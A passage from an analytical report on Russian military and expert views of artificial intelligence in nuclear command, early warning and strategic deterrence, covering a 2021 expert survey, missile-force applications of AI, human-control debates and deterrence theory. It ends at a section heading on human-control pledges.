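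Each expert received a questionnaire individually and did not know who else was answering. Some filled it in during an interview. The experts named factors in their own words, ranked them, and judged how strongly each would be felt in 2022, in 2026 (when the New START treaty was due to end) and in 2036 (when a successor might expire). They had no second round to revise their answers after seeing the others'.

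Nineteen experts named 127 factors between them, most giving six or seven. The twentieth saw no threat to strategic stability at all, and thought that only a combination of accidents and technical failures could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Savelyev and Alexandria merged similar answers and arrived at twenty distinct factors, of which these were the most common:

| Factor | Experts who named it | First places | "Significant" in 2022 | In 2026 | In 2036 |
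|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space weapons | 90% | 9 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Precision weapons | 85% | 1 | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| Missile defence | 80% | 0 | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Cyber weapons | 80% | 0 | 5% | 20% | 55% |
| Third-country nuclear weapons | 75% | 1 | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Non-strategic nuclear weapons | 75% | 2 | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Growing conflict between leading powers | 40% | 5 | 40% | 30% | 20% |

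With twenty experts, each accounts for five percentage points, so space weapons ranked ahead of precision weapons by a single vote. The change over time is more striking. Only one expert thought space weapons had a significant effect in 2022, but twelve expected them to have one by 2036. For cyber weapons, the number rose from one to eleven. Missile defence scored low, with sixteen experts mentioning it but none putting it first, which is also surprising given how often it comes up in Russian diplomacy.

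The score for conflict between the leading powers, by contrast, fell from eight experts to four in the forecast for 2036. Savelyev and Alexandria attribute its low rank to the small number of experts who had named it in the first place, but that does not explain why its score fell. Two of the eight had listed the conflict in Ukraine, which they expected to lose importance. Russia had already invaded Ukraine when the journal published the article in April 2022.

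The experts also made 113 recommendations, and only one was a military-technical response to what other countries were doing. It was probably the suggestion that Russia and China jointly develop new weapons to deter the United States and its NATO allies. The others were for talks, codes of conduct, greater openness and voluntary restraint. Seven in ten experts thought agreements would have to take account of space and precision weapons by 2026, and 65% said the same of cyber weapons.

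This near-unanimity is a little less impressive than it looks. The questionnaire asked how the factors should be taken into account in future, and people who have spent their careers on arms control will naturally propose an agreement. They did not necessarily oppose building weapons in the meantime.

### Where AI might be hiding

AI is not among the six leading factors or in the article's chart of the most common answers, which adds only growing conflict between the powers. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the text. Savelyev and Alexandria do not list all twenty factors, so AI could be among the rest.

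If AI was among the factors named, it received few mentions, perhaps one or two, compared with sixteen for cyber weapons. The six leading factors took 97 of the 127 mentions, and conflict between the powers took eight. That left about 22 mentions for thirteen other factors, an average of fewer than two each. Three of the 22 went to strategic offensive weapons and the treaties that limit them.

AI may instead have disappeared when the authors merged answers, most likely into cyber weapons, since Karasev had put AI under digital technology the year before and Stefanovich's list had a similar heading. The recommendations offer some support for this, because several experts wanted countries to promise not to interfere with early warning or nuclear command, where Karasev feared attacks on AI. But those experts were talking about intruders. None of the published proposals deals with a system that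 misreads an attack without being hacked, or with officers who trust it too much.

AI is less likely to have been counted under precision weapons. Savelyev and Alexandria list high-precision, rapid global strike and hypersonic weapons in that group, but not AI. AI could still matter a great deal there, because it can help a missile recognise its target. An expert who had this in mind might have written "precision weapons" without mentioning the software.

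The best explanation for most of the omissions seems to be that arms control specialists are used to thinking in categories of weapons, and AI is a component of many weapons, not a category of its own. The factor they named most often was a class of weapons that, according to Savelyev and Alexandria, did not yet exist, so they can hardly have left AI out for being too far in the future. Stefanovich wrote at length about AI in nuclear forces in 2019 but left it out of his survey of strategic stability two years later, so an expert's failure to list AI does not prove a lack of interest.

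Nobody asked the twenty experts how dangerous they thought AI was, so the survey doesn't measure that. It does show that AI was not one of the first things that came to mind when they could name anything they liked.

### AI in the "security equation"

On 9 December 2021 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, told foreign military attachés that Russia had proposed a "new security equation" for arms control that would cover all offensive and defensive weapons that matter for strategic stability, and "new areas of confrontation, such as cyberspace, outer space, and artificial intelligence". The wording comes from Interfax's *Russian security proposals cover all types of offensive, defensive weapons* (2021), and TASS's *Russia's "security equation" can strengthen global stability* has almost the same words.

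The equation was about a year old by then, and its earlier public versions had not included AI. In November 2020 Putin told defence officials that it covered every factor affecting strategic stability, with special attention to first-strike forces, TASS reported. The following month Ryabkov mentioned "prospective technologies" but did not say which (*Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's remarks*, 2020). Cybersecurity was added to the equation in 2021. Gerasimov had warned in his December 2020 briefing that confrontation in cyberspace and space made interference with nuclear control systems more likely, according to *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina, 2022).

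Gerasimov did not explain what including AI would mean, and the diplomats do not seem to have taken up the idea at once. In an article written that December, Ryabkov (2021) set out the equation in some detail without mentioning AI. He wanted the talks to concentrate on delivery vehicles, their platforms and deployed warheads that pose a direct threat. Negotiators can count these, but they would have had no obvious way to count software, and Gerasimov did not suggest one.

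The general's remark can't be compared directly with the academics' rankings, because he was listing subjects for negotiation and they were ranking threats by importance. His remark shows that the General Staff regarded AI as an area of military competition and was willing to say so to foreigners.

Russia also had a plausible motive for wanting limits on AI, since SIPRI's evidence suggested that it was behind in the technology. But it was resisting limits in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues recorded that its delegation had doubted that anyone could define a proper degree of human control and wanted each state to set its own standards. Including AI in a bilateral bargain with Washington differed from accepting a general rule because Russia could ask for something in return.

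Competition with the United States is also a theme in wider official statements. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023), an article co-written by Anna Nadibaidze, compares American statements from 2014 to 2023 with Russian ones from 2017 to 2023. It finds that each government had come to treat the other's AI as a threat, partly because of distrust that had little to do with the technology. Officials' statements can serve a negotiating purpose, whereas the survey's anonymous experts had less reason to tailor their answers to an audience.

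Most of those experts did name cyberattacks as a threat, but Romashkina reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry thought it too early to discuss binding agreements even on these, because nobody had experience drafting them for this purpose. She hoped for a document in which Russia and the United States would make a political commitment not to attack each other's strategic control systems.

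## What the missile forces want from AI and where they keep humans, 2021–2024

While academics ranked threats to strategic stability, officers and engineers in and around the Strategic Missile Forces wrote about more ordinary problems, such as predicting when a component would wear out or spotting an intruder near a silo. The main English-language guide to their articles is Shakirov's 2023 review for the European Leadership Network. These officers and engineers want software to do much of the work surrounding nuclear weapons, but they want people to decide whether to use them. This division causes little trouble in peacetime but is harder to maintain when a warning of attack leaves only minutes for a decision.

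### Supplies, repairs and guards

Two older projects show where the missile forces started. In 2015 researchers at the Peter the Great Military Academy proposed a mathematical model for supplying mobile missile units. They wanted it to shorten the whole management cycle by a factor of 1.9, information processing by a factor of 2.8 and decision-making by a factor of 1.3. They also wanted it to double the likelihood that an order would get through during nuclear strikes or electronic warfare. These figures were targets for the model, not field results. If it met them, an hour of information processing would shrink to about 21 minutes, but an hour of decision-making only to about 46.

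The developers of the 2018 neural network for forecasting component life tested it on the air-conditioning equipment that Stefanovich mentioned a year later. According to Shakirov, they focused on how much weight to give each diagnostic sign, so that they could reuse the method on other missile equipment. Air conditioning is a sensible start because it can fail without endangering a missile. But a network learns to predict failures from examples of failure, and there are few examples for parts that rarely break.

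By 2021 the ambitions for AI were wider. Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight classes of task for it in the missile forces. These overlap only partly with the five groups of aims that Romashkina and Stefanovich listed in 2026 for nuclear and missile forces in general.

| Matvienko and Uvarov, 2021 | Closest aim in Romashkina and Stefanovich, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing communications networks and finding the best routes for traffic | Making nuclear command and control more resilient |
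| Protecting automated systems against intrusion | Making nuclear command and control more resilient |
| Designing security systems and telecommunications networks | None |
| Supporting decisions in daily duty and in combat | Planning strikes, adjusting target lists and estimating the chances of getting past enemy defences |
| Guarding fixed sites and mobile launchers' patrol routes with drones and robots | Choosing patrol routes for launchers, aircraft, ships and submarines |
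| Identifying people by biometrics and analysing their behaviour | None |
| Processing sensor signals to judge whether weapons are reliable | More efficient logistics |
| Data input and pattern recognition | Improving the early-warning system |

Several of these matches are loose. Pattern recognition has many uses, and guarding a patrol route is different from choosing one. The later list also deals more openly with fighting a nuclear war. Matvienko and Uvarov mention combat only under decision support. They have no class for early warning, probably because the Aerospace Forces run that system.

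Some of the eight classes fit the term AI only loosely. For example, Matvienko and Uvarov propose judging reliability with adaptive filters, which track a sensor reading and predict its future values. Engineers used such filters long before the current interest in neural networks, and Burenok, whose definition is stricter, would probably not call them AI.

Shakirov recommends that states examine how far AI in auxiliary systems could affect the critical ones, even though most of these jobs look harmless. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), an American study for the State Department, gives an example that closely fits Matvienko and Uvarov's list. A faulty biometric lock at a weapons store could keep out people who have valid orders or let in people who have none.

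Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, rates choosing communication paths as a low-impact use of AI, alongside training and monitoring the condition of equipment. That seems right under normal conditions. But Saltini also writes that Russia is particularly concerned with keeping its nuclear command system working after an attack, including in remote regions. If the network were damaged, software that chose the wrong path could delay the order to retaliate.

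The missile forces have more equipment to show for guarding their sites than for any other task. Karakayev, their commander, has described the Typhoon-M, a vehicle that uses radar and optical sensors to detect sabotage groups. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns. At launch sites for the Yars and Avangard missiles, a system called Dym-2 combines thermal cameras with weapons that can fire in salvos, and can work under human control or autonomously. Plans for the new Sarmat missile include gun turrets that use neural networks to recognise people and objects. Researchers are still working on how to tell friend from foe, which is a serious gap in a weapon that may fire by itself near its own garrison.

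The principle of human control over nuclear weapons evidently does not extend to the guns that guard them. A mistake with those guns could kill a soldier or a passer-by, but it would not launch a missile. Drones are also becoming part of this protection. Karakayev said in December 2025 that the missile forces' drone fleet had more than doubled in a year and that they planned to add drones for reconnaissance and strikes, according to TASS's *Russia’s Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025). A larger fleet does not necessarily mean more AI, since soldiers can fly drones by remote control.

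It is unclear how many of the other uses exist outside journals. Saltini's comparison of the five recognised nuclear powers lists guarding and decision support as current Russian uses, but it relies on experts for this. Russia is the only one of the five for which she cites no official source under any heading. In February 2025 the European Leadership Network (2025) still wrote that the five powers were "considering" AI in functions that might affect nuclear decisions.

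### Automated but not automatic

Russia has long tried to build an automated command system for its forces and weapons. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia adds AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield. In a 2021 article in *Military Thought*, Colonel D. V. Galkin and two other colonels surveyed the military uses of AI. Romashkina and Stefanovich cite them on plans for a single control system that would connect target designation, strike weapons and electronic warfare in the Aerospace Forces and the Ground Forces.

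*Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes what is probably the same article. It lists seven areas for AI, including fire control, air and missile defence, robotics and processing large amounts of data for commanders. The missile forces do not appear in the combined system that Romashkina and Stefanovich describe. According to Saltini, some Russian analysts would build AI into the entire command structure instead of giving it isolated tasks, but she found very little open discussion of nuclear command itself.

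Karakayev uses the Russian terms for "automated" and "automatic" to distinguish systems that need human input from those that don't. He says the system that delivers combat orders to the missile crews is automated, so it still needs human input. He also rejects the idea that progress in AI will eliminate human duty shifts.

A crew on duty is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. It confirms that an order is genuine and carries it out, but it cannot judge whether Russia is really under attack. It therefore protects against a machine starting a launch without authority (unless Perimeter can bypass the crew, as some accounts suggest), but not against a president giving a valid order because of a false assessment.

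Romashkina and Stefanovich are a little more open than Karakayev to using AI to deliver launch orders. They think AI could probably serve in "autonomous" command systems that would get those orders to the nuclear forces under any conditions. "Autonomous" may mean only that such a system keeps working after it loses contact with the rest of the network. If it means that no human has to act between the president and the missile, the system would no longer be automated in Karakayev's sense. Saltini found Russian experts discussing something in between, the "semi-automatic" transmission of launch orders.

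The officers sound firmer about the decision to use nuclear weapons, though to different degrees. Igor Fazletdinov holds that no level of AI should exclude people from the control loop of nuclear systems. Karakayev was more guarded in a December 2024 interview with the Defence Ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, where Romashkina and Stefanovich quote him as saying that for decisions on the use of nuclear weapons "replacing humans is currently inappropriate". Unlike Fazletdinov's rule, the word "currently" leaves room for a later commander to conclude that the technology has become good enough.

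Karakayev was describing present policy, not making a diplomatic pledge, and his sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. A presidential decree of November 2024 on nuclear deterrence is just as narrow. It assigns that decision to the president but does not limit how much of his information at that moment may come from software.

### Early warning and its staff

The case for AI is strongest in early warning, because the sensors produce more data than people can read. Lieutenant Colonel Andrei Zhuravlev argues that humans can no longer process today's volume of radar imagery effectively, and he wants neural networks to do it quickly enough to give a reliable picture of the airspace. According to Saltini's summary, other Russian authors want radars to get better at recognising targets, which older algorithms do poorly.

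She reports that Russian writers consider radar processing especially suitable for AI because a malfunction there carries comparatively little risk, although some worry about how AI would affect a crisis even in a limited role. The worry seems justified, because a misread echo is much more dangerous when an experienced officer has to pass it on at once, without time to look at it again.

Yuri Anoshko, who heads the missile-warning company Radio Technical and Information Systems, would let AI do mathematical calculations and diagnose faults in radar stations. He insists that people must make any decision that relies on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he mentioned the film *The Terminator* as a warning. His boundary is clear for diagnosing a radar fault or starting a war, but less clear for identifying a group of radar echoes as a missile heading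 for Moscow, which is partly mathematics and partly a decision.

According to Shakirov's review, Sergei Suchkov, head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, said that when his centre detected a North Korean launch in March 2022, the radars and command posts registered the detection automatically. The staff then analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was genuine, he said.

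This is the best evidence in the open literature that people do more than watch a screen, though it comes from the official responsible for the system. It was also an easy case, because North Korea was not at war with Russia and the staff did not have to finish in time for a president to retaliate.

Moscow's missile defence works in a similar way, but under greater time pressure. The Don-2N radar near the capital can track more than a hundred complex ballistic targets automatically, but an operator still has to press the button to launch interceptors. The human check takes up valuable seconds, and Russia keeps it even though firing an interceptor by mistake would do far less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch.

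*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), from the London research institute Chatham House, weighs the time that faster analysis could gain against the risk of new false alarms. Both effects could occur in the same warning centre, and how much each matters depends on how the staff use the extra minutes.

### One warning in minutes

RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* ("American Think Tank") summarises a journal article in which the American political scientist Nathan Orlando puts the flight time of a Cold War intercontinental missile at under 30 minutes. He adds that the false alarm of 1983 placed American missiles 20 minutes from Soviet territory. If the missiles had been real and their flight took 30 minutes, they would already have been in the air for about ten.

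Russia does not publish how long the next steps take. The timetable below assumes six minutes to check the warning, six for the president to decide, and eight to send the order and launch the missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What software could do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Satellites and radars detect the missiles | Filter signals and calculate tracks (Zhuravlev, Anoshko) | Supervising the equipment |
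| 10–16 | The warning centre checks the alarm | Estimate the scale, source and possible purpose of the attack (Stefanovich) | Judging whether the launch is genuine (Suchkov) |
| 16–22 | The president decides | Prepare possible responses (Stefanovich) | The decision (2024 decree) |
| 22–30 | The order reaches the crews and the missiles leave | Find a working route through the network (Matvienko and Uvarov) | Human input in the delivery of orders, and crews on duty (Karakayev) |

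If software halved the time needed for checking, the president would have nine minutes instead of six to decide whether to fight a nuclear war. This considerable gain depends on the staff accepting more of the software's work, because checking it against the original signals may use up the three minutes saved.

The centre could avoid this choice by sending the software's estimate to the president immediately and continuing to check it while he deliberates. This would give both the centre and the president more time. But the president's first information about the attack would then come from software, and if it was wrong, the officers would have to convince him of that.

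Faster computing also helps less when the warning comes late. Orlando writes that hypersonic weapons and ways of evading radar could cut decision time to three minutes. In the example above, checking at double speed would take all three minutes. Romashkina and Stefanovich point out that hypersonic weapons are generally slower than long-range ballistic missiles. The defender loses time because he probably detects them later and needs longer to work out where they are going. Romashkina and Stefanovich expect AI to help a command centre identify such targets in time. It could plausibly help work out where a weapon is going, but Russia would still need sensors that detect the weapon sooner.

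### When officers adopt the machine's conclusion

In 2019 Stefanovich worried that officers might base their judgment entirely on a machine's output. The software would then determine the decision even if the chain of command had a person at every point where Karakayev and Fazletdinov want one. According to Saltini, Russia and the other four powers acknowledge the risk that operators will place too much trust in wrong or manipulated data. She adds that real control may become impossible if the software has more information than the operator or works too fast for the operator to step in. Both conditions are likely in a warning centre, because the software is installed there to process more information than an operator can, and faster.

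The European Leadership Network tested some of these situations in tabletop exercises. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI in a crisis, for both data analysis and early warning. Younger participants were more willing to trust the AI's output. The exercises also suggested that leaders are more likely to accept advice that agrees with what they already believe, so a leader inclined to escalate would more readily follow an aggressive recommendation.

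The preference for older systems is mildly reassuring, but a duty officer would learn to rely on a program by working beside it for years while it was nearly always right, and people at a tabletop exercise have not had that experience. McDonnell and colleagues list the loss of human skill as a separate danger. An officer who seldom analyses a radar track by hand will get worse at it, and may be less able to correct the software when it fails.

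They also give an example of how an error could reach the leadership. A headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors, which could be a technical fault or the start of an attack, and the software reports a likely attack. Most of the available training data comes from peacetime, so the software might be least reliable in the situation the military bought it for.

A Russia Matters summary of Saltini's work includes remarks by an unnamed expert who thinks AI does not change the problem very much. People already make nuclear decisions from information that computers have processed, the expert says, so AI is only a difference of degree, and the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. The expert also argues that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operator's presence in 1983 would not have helped, in the expert's view, if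 he had been unable to conclude that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

This argument is persuasive about the mere presence of a human, but it oversimplifies Petrov's judgment. If he only noticed that five missiles were too few, a programmer could put the same rule into an expert system. But a rule to disregard small attacks would be dangerous, because an enemy who learned of it could fire a few missiles at the leadership or the radars. An officer is useful mainly when he can tell that a sensible rule does not apply, which requires information or experience the software lacks.

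The usual Russian answer is to confine AI to a supporting role. That addresses the fear of a machine launching missiles by itself, but Stefanovich objected to the influence AI can have even in a supporting role. Russian officers have considered other failures. A. V. Stepanov, one of Galkin's co-authors, published a separate article on the safety of military AI in 2021, which McDonnell and colleagues cite for the danger that an enemy might attack through the software or that design errors might damage Russia's own systems. But an officer might also agree in good faith with a wrong answer from the AI, and better security would not prevent that.

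Software that shows how it reached its conclusion would help more. The missile forces' definition of expert systems, which Stefanovich reproduced in his 2019 article, includes the ability to explain how they solved a problem. An officer could then see which rule raised the alarm and which readings triggered it, without working through all the raw data. The neural networks that Zhuravlev wants for radar imagery are much harder to inspect. They would also probably save the most time, so the missile forces may have to give up some speed to get an answer that people can check.

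Participants in the exercises also suggested a safeguard: a separate warning system that does not depend on the same AI data. Such a system could catch errors like an American false alarm in October 1960. According to Orlando, a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising Moon. The station corrected the mistake before anyone informed the president. A sensor that detected the heat of rocket engines would not have raised this alarm.

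Russia already has both satellite and radar sensors, and McDonnell and colleagues think it will probably want AI to combine data from land, air, undersea and space sensors more quickly. If one program merges everything into a single estimate, the officer can no longer notice when the satellites and radars disagree. Keeping one source outside the merged system would preserve that check but lose some of the minutes the software was supposed to save.

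## Military theorists on AI and the future of deterrence, 2020–2025

The officers and engineers who write about radars, supplies and guard duty mostly take deterrence for granted. A smaller group of officers and defence scientists has asked whether AI will change how deterrence works. They usually use "deterrence" to mean strategic deterrence, a Russian concept that covers much more than nuclear weapons.

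### Deterrence that continues into a war

Strategic deterrence combines nuclear weapons, conventional weapons and non-military pressure. Russia's 2015 National Security Strategy listed political, diplomatic, economic and informational measures among the means of strategic deterrence. The conventional part relies on long-range precision missiles such as the ship-launched Kalibr and the air-launched Kinzhal. In *Lengthening the bridge*, Massicot (2021) reviewed four articles from *Military Thought* on the purpose of such weapons.

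A nuclear threat has failed if a country has to carry it out, but strategic deterrence can continue after fighting starts. Russia might destroy selected targets with conventional missiles to make an enemy stop before either side uses nuclear weapons. Vasily Burenok led research on this idea more than ten years before his 2021 article on AI, and it has since entered Russian doctrine, according to Fink.

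The author closest to policy is Major General A. Sterlin, whom Massicot identifies as head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate. In 2019 he and two reserve colonels, A. Protasov and S. Kreidin, proposed two roles for conventional missiles. At the regional level, the missiles would stop the most serious non-nuclear attacks before the conflict crossed the nuclear threshold. At the global level, they would hit American missile defences, especially those at sea, so that enough Russian nuclear missiles could get through in retaliation. The three officers wanted commanders to manage conventional and nuclear weapons as a single pool, but did not think conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones, which do more damage for the money.

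In December 2020, Colonel A. Evsiukov and retired colonel A. Khriapin, of the General Staff academy's Center for Military-Strategic Studies, added lasers and hypersonic missiles to the list. They thought leaders could use the Kinzhal when nuclear weapons were unacceptable for political or ethical reasons. In April 2021, General O. Salyukov, commander of the Ground Forces, and Colonel A. Shigin argued for new ground-launched missiles to spare Russia's bombers. The bombers carry both conventional and nuclear cruise missiles, so losing them in a conventional war would also weaken the nuclear force. The argument is sound, though Salyukov's own service would have received the new missiles.

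This kind of deterrence is dangerous because an American president who lost missile-defence ships to Russian conventional missiles would have to judge whether a nuclear strike was about to follow. Kozyulin warned in 2018 that new technology would cause such confusion, and Sterlin's plan could cause it even if every weapon worked perfectly.

### A nuclear-free deterrent

Unlike these plans, one by two other retired colonels, G. Vokin and M. Makarov, depends on AI. In the August 2020 issue of *Military Thought*, they proposed a new class of "distance cybernetic weapons". They define these as a combination of missile technology, aviation, robotics and electronics, so the term does not refer to malware.

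According to Massicot's summary, Vokin and Makarov argue that ballistic missiles are the best way to hit targets anywhere in the world, but suit only fixed targets such as bases and power stations. The missiles also follow a predictable path, which gives missile defences several chances to intercept them. Vokin and Makarov propose using the missile to deliver a winged vehicle steered by AI. The vehicle could evade interceptors, search for its target and switch to a better one on the way. It might also carry combat robots, mines, or food and medicine for Russian troops.

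They expected the weapon to be so accurate and adaptable that Russia would not need to use nuclear weapons, and they recommended it for warning, pre-emption, deterrence and retaliation. These purposes conflict, because a weapon that can find moving targets on the other side of the world could also find and attack mobile nuclear launchers, and an enemy who saw it coming could not be sure that it carried no nuclear warhead. The better it worked, the harder it would be to believe that Russia was keeping it for retaliation. If Sterlin is right that conventional missiles are too expensive to replace nuclear weapons, robots delivered by ballistic missile would presumably be even worse value.

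Vokin and Makarov hold no command and described a weapon that did not exist, so they are further from policy than the other authors here.

### Combat effectiveness and the fog of war

Burenok, the reserve general who heads the rocket and artillery academy, has more influence, since the Defence Ministry has already adopted one of his ideas. According to notes on the European Leadership Network's Russian review, he believes the use of AI will determine how effective armed forces are in combat. If he is right, governments will be less and less able to judge a rival's strength by counting its missiles and warheads. They would also have to assess the rival's software, which they cannot see.

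Burenok himself gives reasons to expect slow progress. According to Fink, he thinks it is easier to build an AI weapon than to automate the command of troops, because situations in battle do not repeat themselves and nobody can write algorithms for all of them. He lists five unsolved problems:

- putting political and military knowledge into a form that a machine can use;
- modelling how people reason from mixed information;
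- letting people and machines talk in ordinary language, even when lives are at risk;
- planning operations from constantly changing data;
- enabling a system to learn while it works.

Language models have since made much progress on the problem of conversation. The lack of repetition is harder to overcome, especially in nuclear war, where a machine has almost no real examples to learn from.

Burenok also warned that it is very risky for designers to let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms. Yet his definition of AI requires a system to learn and adapt, so his warning applies to the quality he values most.

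Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, focuses on what leaders know. He left the ministry in the 1990s and writes as a scholar rather than an official. His 2024 article on nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence lists posts at Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics. He thinks AI should give commanders a clear picture of the political and military situation, even during a cyberattack, and so reduce the "fog of war". This could calm a crisis, because a leader who could see, for example, that enemy bombers were returning to base would have less reason to launch.

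But a clear picture of the enemy's forces does not reveal what the enemy intends to do with them. Some uncertainty also helps deterrence, since submarines and mobile missiles survive because nobody knows exactly where they are. The picture is least reliable during a cyberattack because, as Karasev said, the intruder may have altered it. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, the Finnish researchers Puranen and Kukkola (2025) cite Kokoshin among Russian authors who see AI as both a tool of deterrence and a threat to it.

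Authors from the missile forces and the Combined Arms Academy expect the outcome of future wars to depend on a contest between the two sides' systems for intelligence, command and strikes, according to the notes on the European Leadership Network's review. In such a war, the software that gives the commander a clear picture in Kokoshin's account would be one of the enemy's first targets.

### Complete stability or a false sense of superiority

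Three Defence Ministry researchers, A. A. Protasov, A. V. Shirmanov and S. I. Radomanov, foresee two possible outcomes, according to notes on the European Leadership Network's review. One is a "universal" deterrence in which AI makes strategic stability absolute, and the other is a higher risk of unintended escalation because of an "illusory assured superiority".

The original is probably their article "Technological Developments in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence of a Potential Aggressor", which Puranen and Kukkola cite from the November 2023 issue of *Military Thought*. There is some doubt because the European Leadership Network published Shakirov's review on 13 November 2023, so he either saw the article very early or used an earlier one by the same team. Protasov is probably the reserve colonel who wrote with Sterlin in 2019, which would place him fairly close to the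 General Staff's thinking.

The notes list the outcomes but not the steps that lead to them. The table shows a plausible path to each outcome, reconstructed from other Russian authors' arguments.

| | Universal deterrence | Illusory superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the AI | Both sides, at about the same level | One side is ahead, or believes it is |
| What it does | Detects attacks reliably, keeps orders flowing and helps launchers survive | Finds enemy launchers, plans strikes and improves missile defence |
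| What leaders conclude | No attack would succeed, whether nuclear or conventional | The enemy's retaliation would be weak enough to bear |
| What they do in a crisis | Wait and check the facts | Take a risk, such as a conventional strike on a radar or a base |
| What follows | Neither side attacks | The enemy can still retaliate, or fears a disarming strike and launches early |

Universal deterrence requires AI to help the defender more than the attacker, on both sides at once. That is hard to achieve if, as Karasev pointed out, better information also helps an attacker. Each government would also have to believe that the other could retaliate, and neither can inspect the other's programs. Even then, "absolute" stability seems too much to hope for, since software can fail even when nobody wants a war.

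Creating an illusion of superiority takes much less than achieving real superiority. Russian planners traditionally compare the "correlation of forces" between two sides, and Puranen and Kukkola find that some of them treat AI as a multiplier in this calculation. Puranen and Kukkola cite Colonel General Zarudnitsky and a team led by O. V. Ermolin for the estimate that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Massicot reports a more modest claim by Gerasimov and other leaders, that AI will make reconnaissance and targeting 2.5 times more efficient and strikes twice as accurate.

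The choice of multiplier can decide the result. Suppose one side has 100 missiles with AI and the other has 800 comparable missiles without it. If AI makes a missile five times as effective, the 100 count as 500 and the side with AI is weaker. If AI makes it fifteen times as effective, they count as 1,500 and that side is almost twice as strong as the other. A general who chose the higher multiplier without testing it would have the kind of assurance that Protasov and his colleagues warn about.

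A correct ratio could also mislead him, because even a much weaker enemy might keep enough nuclear missiles to do unacceptable damage. The 2023 article's title suggests that Protasov and his colleagues had a foreign aggressor in mind, but the large multipliers come from Russian officers, so Moscow could come to believe the same illusion.

The two outcomes could also follow one another. If AI eventually secured both sides' retaliatory forces, one side would probably achieve this first, and it might be most tempted to overestimate its advantage in the years before the other caught up.

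### The case for copying American programmes

Russian authors often describe military AI as a race between the United States and China, and argue that Russia must take "mirror measures" to prevent American dominance, according to the notes on the European Leadership Network's review. Puranen and Kukkola record that Putin also called AI a military priority in 2020, as a way to counter American and NATO advantages, and that AI became a priority of the state armament programme for 2027–2033.

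To justify copying the American programmes, an author would need to show that they give a usable advantage, that Russia could match them, and that matching them would work better than some other response. Burenok, who avoided comparing American programmes with Russian ones, falls well short of this. As Fink notes, he also mentions China as a leader in the field but says nothing about its programmes. The Russian article on the legal regulation of military AI described in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* does survey both American and Russian systems, but its author concludes that the technology has developed faster than the law and recommends new rules.

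Russia's ability to match the American programmes is also doubtful. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) finds it hard to establish whether the Defence Ministry has used the AI systems it talks about, and expects Western sanctions to make the ministry's goals harder to reach. Russia has standardised much of its command software and moved to a domestic operating system, Astra Linux, but CSIS finds that deeper institutional problems still keep its command systems from working as a single system. In 2025 the Russian military began to collect data systematically on drone operations and the results of strikes. These data should help it train software for the war in Ukraine, but they are of little use for recognising a nuclear attack.

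Copying also fits poorly with another Russian tradition, the asymmetric response, which avoids expensive competition by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. If American software got better at finding mobile launchers, for example, Russia could protect its deterrent with decoys and better concealment, without needing the same software. The most reasonable argument for mirror measures is that Russia cannot wait for proof of an American advantage, because by then it may be too late to respond. This is a good reason to invest early, but it does not show that Russia should invest in the same things as the United States.

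### Russian caution and Chinese ambition

Puranen and Kukkola offer the best check on how typical these views are. They read Russian and Chinese military and foreign-policy publications from January 2014 to October 2024, grouped their claims about AI by theme, and identified seven core assumptions on the Russian side, one of which is that AI changes strategic stability and strategic deterrence. Protasov's question is therefore quite normal for a Russian theorist. His pessimistic answer is probably also more common than his optimistic one. The literature that Puranen and Kukkola summarise presents AI as making disarming strikes more feasible, and the European Leadership Network also found that the debate leaned towards seeing AI as destabilising. Neither counted authors, so the size of the majority is unknown.

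Vokin and Makarov look less typical. Puranen and Kukkola suspect that Cold War ideas still dominate in Russia and that nuclear weapons and tank numbers remain the main measures of power. They find that Russians mostly see AI as a useful new tool, give it a supporting role in command and worry about it as a threat.

Chinese theorists expect AI to transform war as a whole and see it as a chance for China to leap ahead of the United States. Many foresee a "hybrid intelligence" in which people and machines command together, and Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng imagine a distant future in which AI commands entire formations. Pang Hongliang, of China's National Defence University, thinks that robotic forces could make limited wars between great powers possible. These forces would fight at sea or in deserts, where few people would die and governments could more easily control escalation. Protasov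 and his colleagues could reasonably see this view as the false confidence they fear.

Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain the difference. They also caution against treating Russian military theory as a guide to what the armed forces do. While theorists wrote about winning wars through information, the Defence Ministry kept buying weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars.

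## Russian reactions to pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, 2022–2026

Nuclear powers other than Russia began to promise to keep their nuclear weapons under human control. Russian officials say that Russia follows the same principle, but it has joined none of these pledges, and in 2025 it voted against a United Nations resolution on the subject.

### The pledges of 2022, 2023 and 2024

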